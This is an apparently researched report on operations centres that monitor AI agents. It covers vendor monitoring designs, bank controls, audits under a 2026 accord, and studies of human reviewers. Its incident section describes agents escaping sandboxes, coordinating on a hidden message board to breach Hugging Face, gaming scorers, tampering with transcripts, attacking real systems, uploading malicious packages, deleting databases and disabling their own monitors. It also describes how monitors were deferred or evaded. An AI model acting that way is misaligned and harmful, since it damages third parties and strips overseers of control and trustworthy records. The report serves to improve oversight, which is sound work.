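Many companies that run their own agents on Claude don't want a supplier to keep their data. Under zero data retention, the supplier analyses each prompt and response and then discards it, so it can't compare sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Checking each request separately could miss most of this activity.

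Anthropic's first answer, in June 2026, was to keep all customer data from its most capable models for 30 days. Banks and other regulated firms objected. As Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains, many of them work under rules about who may see material such as privileged legal documents, so the person who reviews a flag has to be one of their own staff. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which opened as a public beta on 23 November, moves both the records and the human review to the customer. It works in five steps:

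1. The customer provides storage in its own cloud account and controls the encryption keys, access rules and audit log. Prompts and responses go there, and neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps another copy.
2. Automated software reads the stored records and looks for patterns across requests. The targets include attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.
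3. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a case file. This contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses.
4. The customer's security team collects the file from storage or through a software interface. It can also have cases appear in the system it already uses for security alerts.
5. The team reviews the flagged transcripts, decides what to do and reports back to Anthropic.

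Anthropic calls the file a Safety Case, which has nothing to do with the safety cases that OpenAI requires for research jobs.

Anthropic's employees can't read the prompts or responses, and the company doesn't use them to train models or classifiers. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic also receives an alert about a case, but without access to the related data. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring, and its employees can't read the conversations either.

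The customer's own access is less clear. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), a news article in Portuguese, reports from Anthropic's documentation that the encrypted records can include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and responses, in a format the customer's staff can't read directly. The same staff are supposed to review the flagged transcripts, so they may need their own copy of the conversations or a tool that opens individual ones. A security team should establish which it needs before its first case arrives.

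This division protects confidentiality but makes the monitor harder to evaluate. Anthropic can't open a case to see whether it was a false alarm, so it depends on what customers report. A customer can judge the cases it receives but not the ones the software missed. To test for misses, the customer could stage a harmless imitation of credential theft and check whether a case appears.

The process is also slow. Abdullahi suggests in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that a customer assign a team to review flagged transcripts and respond within seven calendar days. By comparison, OpenAI's urgent internal alerts usually reach its teams within 15 minutes. A week is soon enough to investigate a stolen login but too late to stop an agent in the middle of a run. The safeguards that check single requests in real time stay on alongside the new layer.

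Patient attackers may be able to avoid detection by the software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) noted in September that Anthropic had not said how much past traffic the software compares at once. Metz's account of the November release gives a storage period of 30 days, with occasional 15-minute scans. If customers keep nothing longer than that, an attacker who waits five weeks between steps will never have two steps in storage at once.

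According to Abdullahi, the system excludes uploaded files, the results of batch jobs, the containers in which Claude runs code, and session data from Claude Managed Agents. The containers and session data matter most to a company that runs agents, since they may hold much of the evidence of what an agent did. Even with full coverage, the software might miss the invoicing agent from the earlier example, because one use of a misplaced but valid token looks nothing like a serious attack.

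OpenAI has been testing a parallel system, Private Safety Processing, which would send the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

More than 100 customers helped design Anthropic's system, and Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tried it before the public beta. Several companies praised it in the September announcement, before the rollout had begun. Their praise is good evidence that the design satisfies their rules on data, but it doesn't show how well detection works. None of these accounts gives a recall figure or a false alarm rate.

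### Banks

Every large US bank whose failure would threaten the global financial system took part in the discussions about Anthropic's design. Banks have also tightened control of the agents they build themselves. After the Hugging Face incident, several large and mid-sized US banks set up internal teams to study how OpenAI's models had bypassed restrictions and whether the banks' own systems had similar weaknesses, according to a November 2026 Reuters story carried by the Hindustan Times. No bank had suffered such an incident.

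Banks are restricting the credentials they give to agents and managing them through the same systems that control employees' access. They are also studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials. If an agent used a loan officer's login, the access log would attribute its actions to the loan officer. A monitor that checked only the log would mistake the agent for an authorised employee, and an investigator might blame the loan officer for what the agent did.

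Limiting how long an agent can run is a crude control, but it doesn't depend on detecting a problem. If an agent starts misbehaving at midnight and nobody reads the alert until eight, a two-hour limit on each run gives it six fewer hours to do damage. Some banks also limit how much work an agent can do, which reduces cost and potential harm.

Banks are keeping passwords, activity records and critical security controls out of agents' reach. The records need to show which systems an agent entered, what it did there and whether a person approved it. Some of these protections existed before the summer, and banks have since tested or extended them.

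Kill switches are at an earlier stage. Banks are reviewing ways to disconnect a malfunctioning agent from other systems and to find any processes it created. They also have to keep the business running after a shutdown, and one person told Reuters that banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. These tests may improve safety as much as the switch itself, because a responder who knows that fraud checks will continue has less reason to hesitate to shut an agent down.

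Most of these controls limit an agent in advance. The story says that banks are improving their ability to spot and stop harmful activity, but it doesn't say whether monitoring agents read trajectories or who answers an alert at night. Its sources are unnamed, and several details, including the time limits, come from only one of them. The story is reasonable evidence of where some banks are heading, but not of how many have adopted each control or whether the controls work.

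In its guidelines on AI risk management, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, urges financial institutions to apply controls in proportion to their exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use. Its separate framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, gives more detailed guidance on how firms can authorise an agent's actions, record them and escalate them to a person. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, describes both documents.

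Pan argues that each human checkpoint should reduce a particular risk, and that banks should measure whether it does. A large transfer to a new recipient may deserve a person's judgement, while collecting documents within tight permissions may not. Pan's argument is also partly about cost. It cites a finding by the consultancy McKinsey that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable cost of running one bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20–25% for the model's tokens. Costs like these give a bank a strong incentive to remove checkpoints.

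Pan proposes measuring how often a checkpoint catches a material problem, changes a proposed action or only adds delay. This measure is sensible for common problems, but a bank would need planted cases to test a checkpoint against rare ones, as a centre does to test alert rules that seldom trigger.

### Contact centres

Contact centres have a longer tradition of live supervision, with managers listening in on calls. In December 2025, Cresta, a company that makes AI for customer service, launched Agent Operations Center. TechIntelPro's *Cresta Launches Agent Operations Center for AI & Human Agent Control* (2025), a reprint of the company's press release, describes a single screen where supervisors can see conversations handled by human representatives and AI agents.

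The software alerts the supervisor to conversations that may need attention, such as those involving a payment dispute or an angry customer. The supervisor can follow several conversations at once. They can give the AI agent directions without the customer noticing a break, write to the customer directly, or force a handoff to a human representative, who receives the history so that the customer needn't repeat it. Representatives and AI agents can also ask the supervisor for help.

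It is much easier for a person to intervene in a contact centre than on a coding platform. A conversation moves at the customer's pace, so a supervisor may have a minute or more to step in, and the customer will often notice a mistake and complain. The supervisor can also judge a refund dispute without reading code. But the time available depends on what the AI agent is allowed to do. If it can issue refunds itself, the money may be gone before anyone opens the conversation. The agent's requests for help are a useful extra signal, but it won't ask when it is confident and wrong.

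The press release contains no figures for missed problems, false alarms or the number of conversations one supervisor can handle. It names large companies that use Cresta's products but does not give the number that use this one. Because AI agents and employees appear on the same screen, a tool bought to monitor the agents also monitors the employees, which raises privacy questions that a centre for coding agents can more easily avoid.

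### Outside auditors by 31 December

Six companies have promised to let outsiders check their controls. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of oversight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists them:

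- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent them from entering technical systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work, and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

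According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day they are to announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committee review compliance by then.

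The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist. They could still measure coverage, plant test cases or read a sample of dismissed alerts, but it would be hard to say whether a company had passed. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirement. Its value for operations centres will depend largely on how much the auditors can see and publish. Separately, Anthropic has said it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own employees, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

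### The centres compared

The published measurements mostly count how much a monitor read and how much it flagged, which helps a centre plan its staffing. To judge how much straying a monitor misses, an outsider would need its recall on live work, meaning the share of straying it catches. None of these organisations has published that figure in the accounts described here.

| Setting | Who is watched | What watches them | Who responds | Published measurements |
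|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal | Coding agents, training runs and evaluations | Probes, review models, investigating agents and telemetry | Security and training teams, with some automatic pauses | Coverage of some workloads; alert times in one replay and one live incident |
| Anthropic, main internal platform | About 30,000 agents at a time | One monitor before each action and another afterwards | Software blocks actions; people read about 50 cases a week | Numbers of decisions, blocks and flags |
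| Anthropic, internal security tests | Models under test | Real-time classifier | Software ends the task, then a person investigates | No detection or false alarm rate |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customers' use of Claude, by people and agents | Software that scans stored records | The customer's security team | No detection or false alarm rate |
| Google DeepMind | Coding agents | Prototype monitor, after the fact | Human reviewers | A million tasks reviewed; most common causes of flags |
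| Several US banks | Agents the banks built | Access controls and activity records | Not reported | None |
| Contact centres using Cresta's product | AI agents and human representatives | Software that raises alerts on live conversations | A supervisor | None |

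## Incident reports: what was missed, caught late or found afterwards

Incident reports show how people actually responded to warnings, not just how a centre is supposed to respond. OpenAI's staff had several warnings in the six weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

### The July break-in, from the centre's side

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. They could all install software components from an internal package server, and they used it to reach first one another and then the internet. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories. They had crossed boundaries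 on communication and access. They had also exceeded the scope of their task, which was to break a particular program and not to look for the answers elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the sequence of warnings.

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent uses an improvised message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team | No response reported |
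| 27 June | A security tool flags scanning inside the research network | Responders, who trace it to ExploitGym and find the message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of the package server | Responders, who find an unauthorised account and signs of administrator-level access | Take the server offline, revoke credentials and fix the weakness; tests resume on 7 July |
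| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer | Asks the next day whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual requests linked to the package server | Responders | Investigate, stop the tests and, on 20 July, find the link to Hugging Face |

The decision on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, is the most instructive. The on-call staff let the activity continue even though they knew which test it came from and that the test's agents were exchanging messages. They may have done so because scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, but OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. A written rule that isolated agents must not communicate would have made the decision easier, because staff wouldn't have had to judge whether the scanning was legitimate.

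On 5 July responders fixed a compromised server and closed the route the agents had used, but the agents kept the same tasks and habits. Although responders had identified the agents' message board eight days earlier, the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know about it or grasp its significance. The agents got back onto the internet just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the tests resuming, and had a new message board by that afternoon.

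The alert of 19 July came from agents' attacks on OpenAI's own research systems, which were separate from the Hugging Face break-in. Investigators connected the two when they found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved. By then the break-in was over, because Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI responded about twelve days after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July.

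Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the same report that the company had missed, and failed to act on, several warnings. OpenAI conceded only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, and OpenAI's responders presumably handled many other alerts in those weeks that came to nothing, which the report doesn't count. But finding the message board didn't require hindsight, because the responders found it in June.

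Ending the activity also took longer than stopping the tests. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. To be sure it has stopped a model, a centre needs a reliable list of where the model runs.

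### Why the monitors were off

OpenAI had concentrated its monitors for misaligned behaviour on employees' coding agents and was not running them on these tests. During hacking tests, it also switches off the safeguards that block dangerous requests, because they would hide what a model can do. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads and raises alerts, since such a monitor need not change the model's performance.

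OpenAI later ran its auto-review model, which checks risky tool calls in the company's coding product, on a set of the July runs. In preliminary experiments, the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI's replay with its expanded monitors also produced an early alert.

Switching on the monitors that OpenAI had in July might have achieved less. METR and Redwood Research tested the version in use up to 21 July. According to Diario TI, they found that the monitor reviewed an agent only when it handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could put off its review indefinitely. This weakness would have mattered in the July incident because the main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

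### What a monitor of single trajectories could have seen

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, and they were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored, to trick the scorer into passing them.

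The agents divided up the work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 runs METR sampled at random had at some point received work that traced back to it. A monitor that reads one trajectory at a time would have trouble recognising this coordination. Agents posted messages with the same permissions they needed to install software, so the tool calls could pass for ordinary use of the package server. The agent that found a password was often not the one that used it. On 10 July, one agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others, so an agent that picked them up had no search for them in its own trajectory. Some agents risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the group. Such a run looks like an unsuccessful attempt, and the benefit appears in another agent's trajectory.

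Coordination left traces in single runs because the agents wrote about it openly in their chains of thought. One wrote "We've found other agents!" when it came across the message board. A monitor that read this would have had good reason to raise an alert, but it could not have told from one run whether two agents had swapped a file name or several hundred were running a joint operation, which would call for different responses.

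Even a monitor that flags only 10% of the agents on the board would probably have raised some flags. Over 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message, and the chance of flagging none of 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Among 1,200 agents, the monitor would raise about 120 flags. This rough calculation assumes that its mistakes are independent. They may not be, because agents that run on the same model reason alike and a monitor might misread all of them in the same way. Even so, missing every agent is a smaller danger than the centre treating the flags as 120 minor cases and closing each one as an odd use of the package server. An investigator who can search for other alerts that mention the same server would have a much better chance of recognising them as one large case.

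Server telemetry could have helped without anyone reading trajectories. If agents need a server only for downloads, counting how many are creating things on it is an easy check. In early July the agents' activity was heavy enough to bring the server down.

METR also found that agents had tampered with the transcripts. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%), the recorded result of a tool call was not what the displayed command had produced. All the examples METR saw were small tests, and the tampering was aimed at the automatic scorer, not people. But OpenAI states that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both could be true if METR's copies came from a different record, but the two reports leave this unresolved. A centre has to know which of its records an agent can alter, and this disagreement is a good reason to compare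 transcripts with telemetry.

OpenAI is the only source on how the warnings were handled. METR's inquiry covered what the agents did and why, but not OpenAI's safeguards or response. METR's staff had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so the totals are better read as estimates than exact counts.

### Anthropic's search of old test runs

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching its past hacking tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In each incident, Claude had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. Claude had been told it had no internet access,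 but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and it broke into the real systems of three organisations.

Nobody had acted on the evidence in the records. In four of the runs, all against the same company, the model recognised in its reasoning that the target was real and continued anyway. In another, it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. In the remaining run, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. No responder at Anthropic ended any of these attacks, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed them either.

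The earliest incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began looking on a Thursday, halted all its hacking tests the same day, identified the three incidents on the Friday and notified the victims on the Monday.

The review initially missed a fourth incident, from January, because Anthropic's search had left out the set of transcripts containing it. Anthropic found the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The discovery led to the much wider search of 481 million transcripts described earlier, which found no further cases of similar severity.

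A later review can check old records for problems nobody had thought of when the records were made. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had less reason to check whether sealed test environments were really sealed. Afterwards, it could check every stored run. A live monitor checks only for what its designers have told it to look for, or what it can recognise as wrong at the time.

Investigators also have time to test an explanation. In July Anthropic thought, based on Claude's stated reasoning, that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. Its researchers later reran the models from points partway through the transcripts, with the evidence changed. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded the package, mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic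 now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. A responder can't do these experiments during a run, and would do better to pause the run than to try to work out what the agent believes.

Old cases are also useful for testing new monitors. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The automated check for Claude Code, which doesn't read the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A new monitor that reads the chain of thought after the run caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. These results have the same weakness as OpenAI's replay, because Anthropic chose the cases and already knew what had happened.

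A review after the fact can't stop an incident, and it depends on someone having kept the records. Live monitoring would have had plenty of time to catch these cases, because the runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Even in the shortest run, a check every half hour would have given about 20 chances to notice the problem. Anthropic also concludes that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A fixed rule against outside connections would have been simpler, because it doesn't depend on what the model believes.

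### Two hours at Meta, nine seconds at PocketOS

In March 2026 the news site The Information reported an incident at Meta. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. The advice was faulty, and when the employee followed it, sensitive company and user data was exposed for two hours to staff who had no permission to see it.

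A centre could have shortened those two hours by watching for any sudden widening of access to sensitive data, whether a person or an agent caused it. Watching the agent probably wouldn't have helped, because its trajectory would have ended with a forum post, a minor breach of a communication boundary, and a person then made the damaging change. Requiring approval before an agent posts would have given the engineer a chance to spot the mistake, but an engineer relying on the agent for the analysis might well have approved the post. A second check on any change that opens sensitive data to many more people would be a more dependable safeguard.

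In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds, too quickly for any responder to act. The only earlier sign was that the agent took a token from an unrelated file. A monitor that checked each call before it ran might have stopped the agent there. Otherwise, an operations centre could only have helped beforehand, by searching the company's files for forgotten tokens and checking what each one could delete. A backup that the same token couldn't reach would have limited the damage even if every other control had failed.

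An agent can also weaken the centre itself. The Standard's *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that in October 2026 one of OpenAI's agents disabled security alerts after misreading an instruction.

### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

People failed to act on warnings from automated systems long before AI agents existed. The standard example is Knight Capital, an American stock trading firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described what happened in an October 2013 order against the firm.

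In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which kept an old, defective function that the new code would reactivate. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error involving this function. It sent 97 emails before trading opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

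After the market opened, the faulty server sent out millions of unwanted orders. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made it worse. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate written procedures for responding to such an event.

The emails gave Knight nearly an hour and a half to hold back one server, but they failed as a warning because nobody had the job of reading them and they looked like routine messages. Knight needed alerts that went to someone with a duty to respond. At OpenAI on 27 June, people read the alert and traced its cause, then decided to let the test continue. OpenAI needed an agreed rule about which findings require a pause. Since July it has been writing one that sets triggers, including unauthorised coordination between agents,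 and states clearly who may stop the activity.

Knight's attempted repair shows that responders under pressure can spread a fault when they misunderstand the system. This is a reason for centres to stop a process before diagnosing it, wherever stopping is safe.

### What the cases share

| Case | Earliest useful signal | What ended it | Could a centre have acted in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Message board and internet access, seen around 26 May | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July; OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July | Yes, with weeks to spare |
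| Anthropic's first three incidents | Outside connections from sealed tests | PyPI removed the package; one model stopped itself; no responder intervened | Very probably |
| Meta | Data opened to staff without permission | Access ended after two hours | It could have shortened the exposure |
| PocketOS | A token taken from an unrelated file | The deletion finished | No; only a prior block |
| Knight Capital | First email at about 8:01 | Staff stopped the system about 45 minutes after trading opened | Yes |

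In every case except PocketOS, there were hours or weeks in which to act. Faster detection would have helped Anthropic and Meta, but at OpenAI and Knight the first warnings came early enough and the failure came afterwards. A centre should therefore measure both how quickly its monitors raise an alert and how long a correct alert waits before someone with the power to act on it does so.

Many of the agents strayed after they got stuck. The PocketOS agent had hit a credential mismatch. In two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude couldn't reach its intended target and looked for another. In ExploitGym, OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. A simple way for a centre to direct its attention might be to review a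 run more closely after repeated failures, or when the task has no record of success. This is only a suggestion, because incident reports leave out the agents that got stuck and behaved well.

### What incident reports leave out

That omission affects any conclusion drawn from these cases. The published cases are mainly ones where a centre failed and someone found out. When a centre stops an agent early, there is usually little to report. For example, the public knows only how many actions Anthropic's monitor blocked in August, not what they were. When nobody notices an agent straying, there is no report at all.

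Suppose 100 agents seriously misbehave in a year. The centre stops 85 of them in time, 10 cause visible harm and 5 go unnoticed. If only the 10 harmful cases become public, the public record would look the same as if the centre had stopped 5 and missed 85. Incident reports therefore can't be used to estimate what share of serious cases a centre catches. They can't be used to rank companies by safety either, because a company that searches its records for incidents and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

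Companies also choose what to disclose. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in September that it hadn't publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. It did so the day after outside researchers published a report on roughly 17,000 posts they had found on a long-dormant German wiki, and then promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Its October disclosure was more open but still uneven. It described two cases of weakened monitoring in detail. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) also mentions several cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off, but doesn't describe them individually.

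Independent investigators face this pressure too. METR acknowledges that, while drafting its August report, it worried that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its findings. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

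Unnoticed cases are still the hardest to account for. Anthropic's six runs were recorded as ordinary tests for about three months, and Anthropic looked for them only because another company had disclosed a failure of its own.

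## Studies of the people who oversee agents

Incident reports record what responders did, but rarely why. For example, they don't explain why OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that the test need not stop. They also include little about how tired responders were or how many other alerts they had read. Experiments, interviews and surveys reveal more about the people, but most of this research concerns people who check their own agents' work, or analysts in ordinary security centres, so it applies only indirectly to responders who watch other people's agents.

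### Automation leaves people the hard cases

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the operator's remaining job harder. Machines take over the routine work, and people keep the rare cases that the machines can't handle. But people learned the process and stayed in practice by doing the routine work. After months of only watching, an operator may have to step in with less skill than before and a poorer idea of what is going on.

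A centre with staged monitors creates this situation on purpose. In the three-stage example, people read 28 alerts a day from a million runs. Someone who never sees ordinary runs has little to compare those 28 with. Random checks of discarded runs would give responders some of the routine practice they have lost.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They add that people who rely on agents while learning a task may never understand it well enough to oversee it.

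### Experiments on missed errors

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

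Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. So a responder's confidence that an alert is harmless may be a poor reason to skip a second check.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this holds for operations centres, a responder who watches billing agents needs knowledge of billing more than experience with agents.

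Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself, but a centre that presses responders to close alerts in five minutes should still check whether they start to miss more problems.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers was much larger and measured vigilance more directly. Refusals of a dangerous command fell as sessions went on. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but if people who click quickly were more likely to reach fifty prompts, part of the fall would come from a change in who was still answering.

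In the same experiment, the testers added little to the automated check. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six that it had allowed, so together they would have stopped 943. These commands were clearly dangerous, the kind an automated check handles well. People may add more when a decision depends on information the software doesn't have, such as whether another team has agreed to share a token.

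### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate at the same time. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot can work alone and how long each interaction takes. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the usual formula, which can be rearranged as

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

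Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with it. While one robot runs alone, the operator has time to deal with NT / IT others, so one operator can handle NT / IT + 1 robots in total.

If a coding agent can safely work alone for 55 minutes and then needs five minutes of a person's time, the fan-out is 55 / 5 + 1 = 12. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* reports that earlier research found one operator could command eight to twelve robots, so this figure is at the top of that range.

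Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the fan-out formula assumes an operator who moves from one robot to the next in sequence and never has to deal with false alarms. Twelve agents taking perfect turns would leave the responder no spare time, so a queue forms whenever two requests coincide.

If the agents ask for help at random and the interventions vary in length around the same averages, a standard queueing calculation gives a wait of about 11 minutes before the responder gets to each agent. With six agents, the wait falls to about three minutes. A centre that needs quick responses therefore has to leave its responders idle much of the time.

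Simultaneous alerts cause longer delays than randomly timed ones. If an expired login stops all twelve agents at once, the responder reaches the last one after 55 minutes. Agents that stray in coordination, as OpenAI's did in July, could also set off many alerts at once, when a quick response matters most. The best remedy is often for an investigating agent to group alerts with a common cause, so the responder can treat them as one.

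False alarms also reduce the fan-out. If each agent causes one false alarm for every real request, and both take five minutes, the responder spends ten minutes on each agent for every 55 minutes it runs. The fan-out drops from 12 to 6.5. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) identify another reason for overestimates: operators use their own judgement about how long to leave a robot alone.

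The fan-out formula can give very large numbers when AI monitors watch the agents. If each agent triggers one alert every 1,000 hours and a person takes ten minutes to handle it, using the time between alerts as the neglect time gives a fan-out of about 6,000. The estimate depends on the monitors' recall, because neglect time is how long an agent can *safely* run alone, and an agent can go wrong without triggering an alert.

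### What users and developers do in practice

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. According to the company, approval fatigue appeared within weeks of launch, and users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. The approval rate published in August was 97%. Users may have become less careful, but the mix of users and prompts may also have changed.

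Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some rejections were probably about taste rather than safety. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a decision about what an agent should do than with a long series of commands. This is a reason to involve them when the centre sets boundaries.

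Tired users also turn off the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. An organisation that relies on these approvals as a safeguard should check how many of its staff still see them.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them experienced, for about an hour each in July and August 2025. They asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing the result.

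The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed it. Some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. When an agent went off track, redirecting it often didn't work, and one developer described having to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Most of the effort went into planning and later review, and the developers used four shortcuts to keep the review manageable:

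- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

These shortcuts save time, and the developers would struggle to review everything without them. But the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment show that trusting the tests can fail. Trusting the plan would fail with the invoicing agent, because its plan to update a library did not include using another team's token.

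Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked, and they mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. People who run agents for hours may watch them more or leave them alone for longer, and the study can't show which is more common. But it suggests that a centre shouldn't rely on the engineer who started an agent to notice when it strays from its task.

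### Where the 71% comes from

The 71% burnout figure that Srikumar and Nguyen cited in July 2026 matches one in Tines' *Voice of the SOC Analyst* (2022). Starting in December 2021, Tines surveyed 468 full-time security analysts in the United States through the online survey company Pollfish. Of these, 47.6% said they felt very burned out and 23.7% somewhat burned out.

Tines ran this survey itself. It sells software that automates security work, as Dark Reading's *More Than 70% of SOC Analysts Experiencing Burnout* mentioned at the time, and it recommended automation as part of the solution. This commercial interest doesn't make the answers false, but the figure comes from one country during the pandemic, about five years ago, so it isn't a current measurement of security staff in general.

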